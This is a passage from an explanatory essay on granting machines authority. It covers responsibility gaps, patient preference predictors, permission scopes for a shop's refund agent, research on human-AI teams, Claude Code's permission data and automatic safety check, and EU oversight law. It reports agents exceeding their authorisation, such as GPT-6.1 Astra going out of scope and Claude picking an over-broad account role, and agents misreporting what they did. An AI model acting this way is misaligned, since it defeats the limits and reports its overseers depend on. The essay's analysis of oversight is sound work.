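One reply is that someone is responsible for deploying the machine. If a hospital adopts a model knowing that it misses two in every 100 dangerously ill patients, the hospital has accepted those misses, even though it can't know in advance who the patients will be. It has to justify that choice, as it would for a drug with rare side effects. If it never found out the error rate, it was negligent. A patient can then say that the hospital wronged her.

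Whether this closes the gap depends on what people want responsibility for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility helps settle who should be punished or pay compensation, and helps prevent future problems. A hospital can agree beforehand to compensate anyone the model harms and assign someone to fix the model's faults, even if no one is guilty. Punishment is harder because it seems unjust to punish someone for something she could neither foresee nor control. The gap is therefore most serious for killing and imprisonment, where victims may reasonably want someone to condemn.

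A different reply is to make machines respond to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot able to tell combatants from civilians should also be able to interpret people's blame and respond appropriately. That might make the robot safer, but a victim's family may want remorse, and correcting the robot's error rate doesn't show remorse.

Human organisations have responsibility gaps too. If five departments each make a small slip and a patient dies, perhaps no one did anything bad enough to deserve blame for the death. Machines could make such cases more common, particularly if the person an organisation names as responsible had no time to check what they approved.

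### Predicting what a patient would choose

In most of these cases, a machine doesn't have to judge like any particular person to deserve authority. A patient with an infection needs the right antibiotic, no matter who would have chosen it. But when a patient can't speak and left no instructions, doctors often ask the family what the patient would have chosen, so a good answer has to capture that patient's own judgement.

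Families aren't very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients what they would want in imagined situations and asked their relatives or chosen representatives to guess the patients' answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background.

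Accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want to live on with it, and that families guess correctly 68% of the time in both groups. A predictor that always answers "refuse" is right more often, 80% of the time, but it is wrong about all 20 patients who would want the treatment. Families would be right about roughly 14 of those 20. Critics also objected that such a predictor ignores the patient's own values and reasons.

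In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as her emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions, and then ask it what she would choose. Suppose a retired teacher has a severe stroke and may need a ventilator for months. A statistical predictor would use her age and perhaps her religion. The personalised model might use emails she wrote while her husband was on a ventilator, saying she would never want that for herself, and its answer would then reflect a reason of her own.

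This answers the objection about the wrong kind of evidence, but other objections remain. Digital twins have so far been poor at capturing what distinguishes one person from another. The teacher may have written thousands of emails about her garden but only two about ventilators, and she may have been exhausted when she wrote those two. People also adapt to disability better than they expect, so what she wrote in good health might not match what she would want now.

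Checking the model is hard because the patients it is meant for can't say whether it was right. Developers can test it on people who can answer, but those people are mostly imagining an illness. Developers can at least ask the model whether a patient would want the ventilator and then whether she would want to go without it, and discard the prediction if the two answers conflict.

The deepest objection is that a correct prediction isn't a choice. A friend who can predict how someone will vote still isn't allowed to cast her vote. In Raz's terms, people have strong reason to decide for themselves how to live with severe disability. The teacher can't do that now, so the alternative to the model is a guess by her daughter or a doctor. The daughter may remember the same emails, and she may also know that her mother changed her mind afterwards. But she may be unable to separate her mother's wishes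 from her own wish to keep her alive.

The case for giving the model authority would be much stronger if the teacher had agreed to it while she was well. She could have chosen which writings it learned from, tried it on some questions, and said whether it should be able to overrule her daughter or only advise her. People already appoint relatives to decide for them, and those relatives have authority because they were appointed, even if someone else could better guess what the person would want. A model she had appointed would have authority for the same reason, within the limits she had set. Without her agreement, its prediction is evidence for her daughter and doctors to weigh.

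## How permission is granted to machines in practice

The retired teacher could limit a model's authority by saying whether it may overrule her daughter. A company that deploys an AI agent also has to set limits, mostly in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. With such tools, a model's wrong answer can lead to a wrong payment or a deleted file. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), what matters is whether the agent's authority matches its task and whether anyone can see an important change before it takes effect.

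### What a grant of permission contains

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop has to settle six things:

1. The task. "Settle customers' refund requests" is fairly definite. "Keep customers happy" would leave the agent to work out how much of the shop's money that is worth.
2. The scope, meaning the actions and resources that the permission covers. The agent might read the orders of the customer who wrote in, but nobody else's, and send money only to the card that paid.
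3. Which actions the agent may take without asking, such as small refunds for lost parcels.
4. Which actions need approval. The agent prepares a large refund, and a person releases it.
5. The log. The payment and email systems record what the agent did, when, and what information it had.
6. Revocation. The permission ends on a set date, or earlier if someone withdraws it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways of giving AI agents access. An agent can have standing permission for routine actions that do little harm and are easy to undo. For serious actions, it should get access only when needed and for as long as the job takes, in some cases after a person approves. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, such as one that examines photos of damaged goods, it should pass on only the access that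 part requires. The paper also proposes that access end automatically if monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that could carry such a permission. The credential names the human owner who issued it and the agent that may use it. It expires after a set time, and the owner can revoke it early. Both papers are proposals, so they don't show how well these arrangements work in a real company.

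A limit on an AI agent can be an instruction to the model or a block in other software. If a shop's prompt includes "never refund more than £50", the limit holds only as long as the agent complies. If the payment system rejects any larger refund from the agent, the limit holds even when the agent doesn't comply. But a block works only for limits that someone can write as an exact rule, so the payment system can't stop the agent from unfairly refusing a refund.

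### Sorting the refund agent's actions

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Three matter most to the shop: the cost of an error, whether anyone can undo it, and how much the task depends on context, especially context missing from the shop's records. The shop could sort the actions as follows.

| Action | Cost of an error | Can the shop undo it? | Depends on unrecorded context? | Permission |
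|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Low | Nothing to undo | No | Without asking |
| Refund £30 for a parcel the courier lost | Low | Seldom, once the money has gone | Seldom | Without asking, up to a daily total |
| Refund £600 for a laptop that arrived broken | High | Seldom | Sometimes | With approval |
| Refuse a late return | Low for the shop, perhaps high for the customer | Yes, if the customer complains | Often | With approval |
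| Close an account for suspected fraud | High | Partly | Often | A person decides |
| Raise its own refund limit | High | Partly | Sometimes | Outside the scope |

The daily total matters because an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly. A wrong £30 refund is trivial, but 5,000 of them overnight would cost £150,000.

Refusing a late return can be a mistake, even though it looks safe because no money leaves the shop. A manager may have told the customer by phone that she could have another two weeks, and the agent can't know this unless someone wrote it down. Requiring a person to approve the refusal helps only if the request goes to that manager or to someone who will check with the manager. A clerk who sees the same records as the agent would probably refuse the return too.

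The table also leaves room for disagreement. A shop that cares more about its reputation than about fraud might let the agent accept late returns on its own and require approval only before refusing one. That choice is about the shop's values, and Moor would want people to make it.

### Whom people choose to rely on

People's willingness to rely on a machine doesn't closely follow how well it performs. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast, among other things, how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. A later paper by the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if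 they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right to overrule a machine may therefore make people accept it without making its decisions better.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, for example, they relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The two papers are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm perform.

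People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, 2019) reports four laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two online field studies with over 56,000. People trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for those that seemed objective, such as analysing data. But describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. So people may keep a decision for themselves because it seems subjective, whether or not anyone has tested a machine on it.

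Over-reliance is the opposite mistake. In a newspaper column, the management professor Kim Byoung-pil describes a Chinese farmer who had received useful advice from an AI system about planting and fertiliser, and gradually stopped checking what it told him. He then sprayed a herbicide the system recommended over acres of sesame, and by the next day much of the crop had withered. This is only one case, but a machine, like Kahneman and Klein's auditors, may be good at one part of its work and bad at another.

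### What people and AI achieve together

Many companies try to avoid both mistakes by having a person make the final decision with a machine's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

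$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

where the two averages are the performance of the human-AI team and of whatever it is compared with, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the team scored 5 points higher.

Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment (g = −0.23). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI (0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (−0.54). Teams did worse on decisions, where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to gain when the task was to create something, such as a text or image (0.19), but this could be due to chance.

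Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 bird cases. With the reviews, people overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

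Those experiments date from before mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, which is also slightly biased against the teams because luck can help decide whether the people or the AI scored higher in an experiment. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

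In the newer analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. But the result fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give an X-ray to a radiologist or to the AI rather than have one correct the other. It also supports letting the refund agent take some actions without approval and keeping others for people, instead of having a clerk review all of them.

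*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial in Kenya that shows how much can depend on who receives an AI's advice. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in food, farming, car washing and other trades. Four in five had never used generative AI. From May to November 2023, half of the owners could use WhatsApp to consult a business adviser built on GPT-4.

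The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant overall effect on revenues and profits. But an earlier working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

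According to the working paper, both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. In another draft, Otis and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the weaker owners seeking help with harder problems. The trial is much better evidence for the split between the groups than for either explanation, because nobody randomly assigned how the owners used the adviser.

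In the invented example of two nurses, the weaker nurse gained by following a model's definite answer to a narrow question. The Kenyan adviser offered suggestions about running a whole business, and the owner had to decide which ones suited the business. If the working paper's explanation is right, using the advice well took some of the judgement that the weaker owners lacked. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a newer one that collected more information about each business might do less harm.

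### What users of agents do

Programmers have used agents more than most people, so the best data on permissions come from them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

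Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user had noticed a mistake. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

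Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real rates of involvement are probably lower.

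In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that for most subscribers a second AI system, instead of the user, would check actions, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. People may think harder about a plan because it concerns what they want, while a request to run a single command seems like an interruption. Or the plans may have needed more changes.

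To test whether users were checking permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous requests shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

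According to the published counts from this experiment, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automatic check had let through. Combining their refusals with the check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the share caught by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic both sells the product and ran the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automatic check, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In the refund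 example, this means relying more on a narrow scope and less on any check, human or automatic.

Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that would have given full control of the account. The automatic check blocked this because it went beyond the request. In October, Anthropic said it would make the same kind of check the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published tests cover only Claude Code.

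### Being competent and keeping to a mandate

An agent can become better at its task while becoming worse at staying within its permissions. On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at completing complex tasks but was less reliable at keeping to users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

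*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and fell short in how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up when a task got difficult. This may be part of the same problem, because an agent that tries harder to finish will more often reach a point where it can only continue by exceeding its permission. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. The press reports don't give the rate of these failures, which makes it hard to judge how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

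Suppose the shop tests two refund agents on 100 complaints. One settles 80 and always stays within its limits. The other settles 95, but in ten cases it promises customers store credit that it has no authority to give. A test that counts only settled complaints would favour the second agent, although it oversteps its authority as Baier's babysitter did. The shop has to measure breaches separately. It also has to include tasks that the agent can't finish without a breach, where the right result is to stop and ask.

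If an agent may misreport its own work, the shop also needs records that don't come from the agent, such as the payment system's log of which refunds went out.

Revocation takes time as well. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model meant to work offline during training reached a public chatbot (Mint reports that it wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A refund agent could send a lot of money in that time, so a limit on the daily total is useful even if someone is watching the log.

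### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include judging whether someone is creditworthy, choosing job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

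These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

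Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, an overseer can comply by monitoring the system and stepping in when needed, which is closer to what experienced users of Claude Code do.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan counts as significant, but refusing a £30 refund hardly would. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human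 intervention and contest the decision.

A company might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule, by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice therefore considered who had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, not just who signed.

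European data protection authorities had already said in guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But neither the guidance nor the ruling specifies how often a reviewer must disagree with a machine, or how long she must spend on a case, to meet that standard. If she agrees with every recommendation, she may be careless, or the recommendations may all be right.

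### Whether an approver adds judgement or a signature

An approver adds judgement only if she would stop some of the wrong actions. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, L the loss from each wrong one, d the share of wrong ones that she catches, and c the cost of her looking at one action. Leaving aside good actions that she wrongly stops, approval is worth its cost if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

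Suppose 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses the whole amount, and each review costs £2 of a clerk's time. If the clerk catches 90% of the wrong ones, review is worthwhile for refunds above about £111. If she catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to about £735, and at 5% it is £2,000. The refund for the £600 laptop is therefore worth reviewing at the 90% catch rate but not at the testers' rate. The real catch rate for refunds could be quite different, since refunds are easier to understand than computer commands.

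Asking for approval more often can lower d, as it seemed to in the experiment. A shop that sends its clerk every refund may make her worse at catching the few that matter. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting routine actions through and requiring more of the approver, such as written reasons, when the stakes or uncertainty are high. They also want people to keep doing some of the work, because someone who never handles a refund may lose the ability to judge one.

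In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. It seems reasonable to ask the same of companies, and Anthropic's experiment shows that oversight can be tested cheaply.

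A clerk's signature has some value even if she exercises no judgement, because it gives the customer someone to complain to. But she may then take the blame for decisions she had no time to examine. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this arrangement, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. If the shop wants someone to answer for the agent's mistakes, it would be fairer to name the manager who set the agent's limits and chose how many refunds the clerk must review in an hour.

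The shop can measure d by occasionally sending the clerk a deliberately wrong refund request, with the payment disabled. If she approves most of these, the shop should send her fewer cases or give her better information, and shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard until she catches more. These tests would miss the manager's contribution, because nobody can design a test around a promise that only the manager remembers. To detect that contribution, the shop would have to review late returns that the agent would have refused but the manager allowed, and find out how often she knew something that wasn't in the record.
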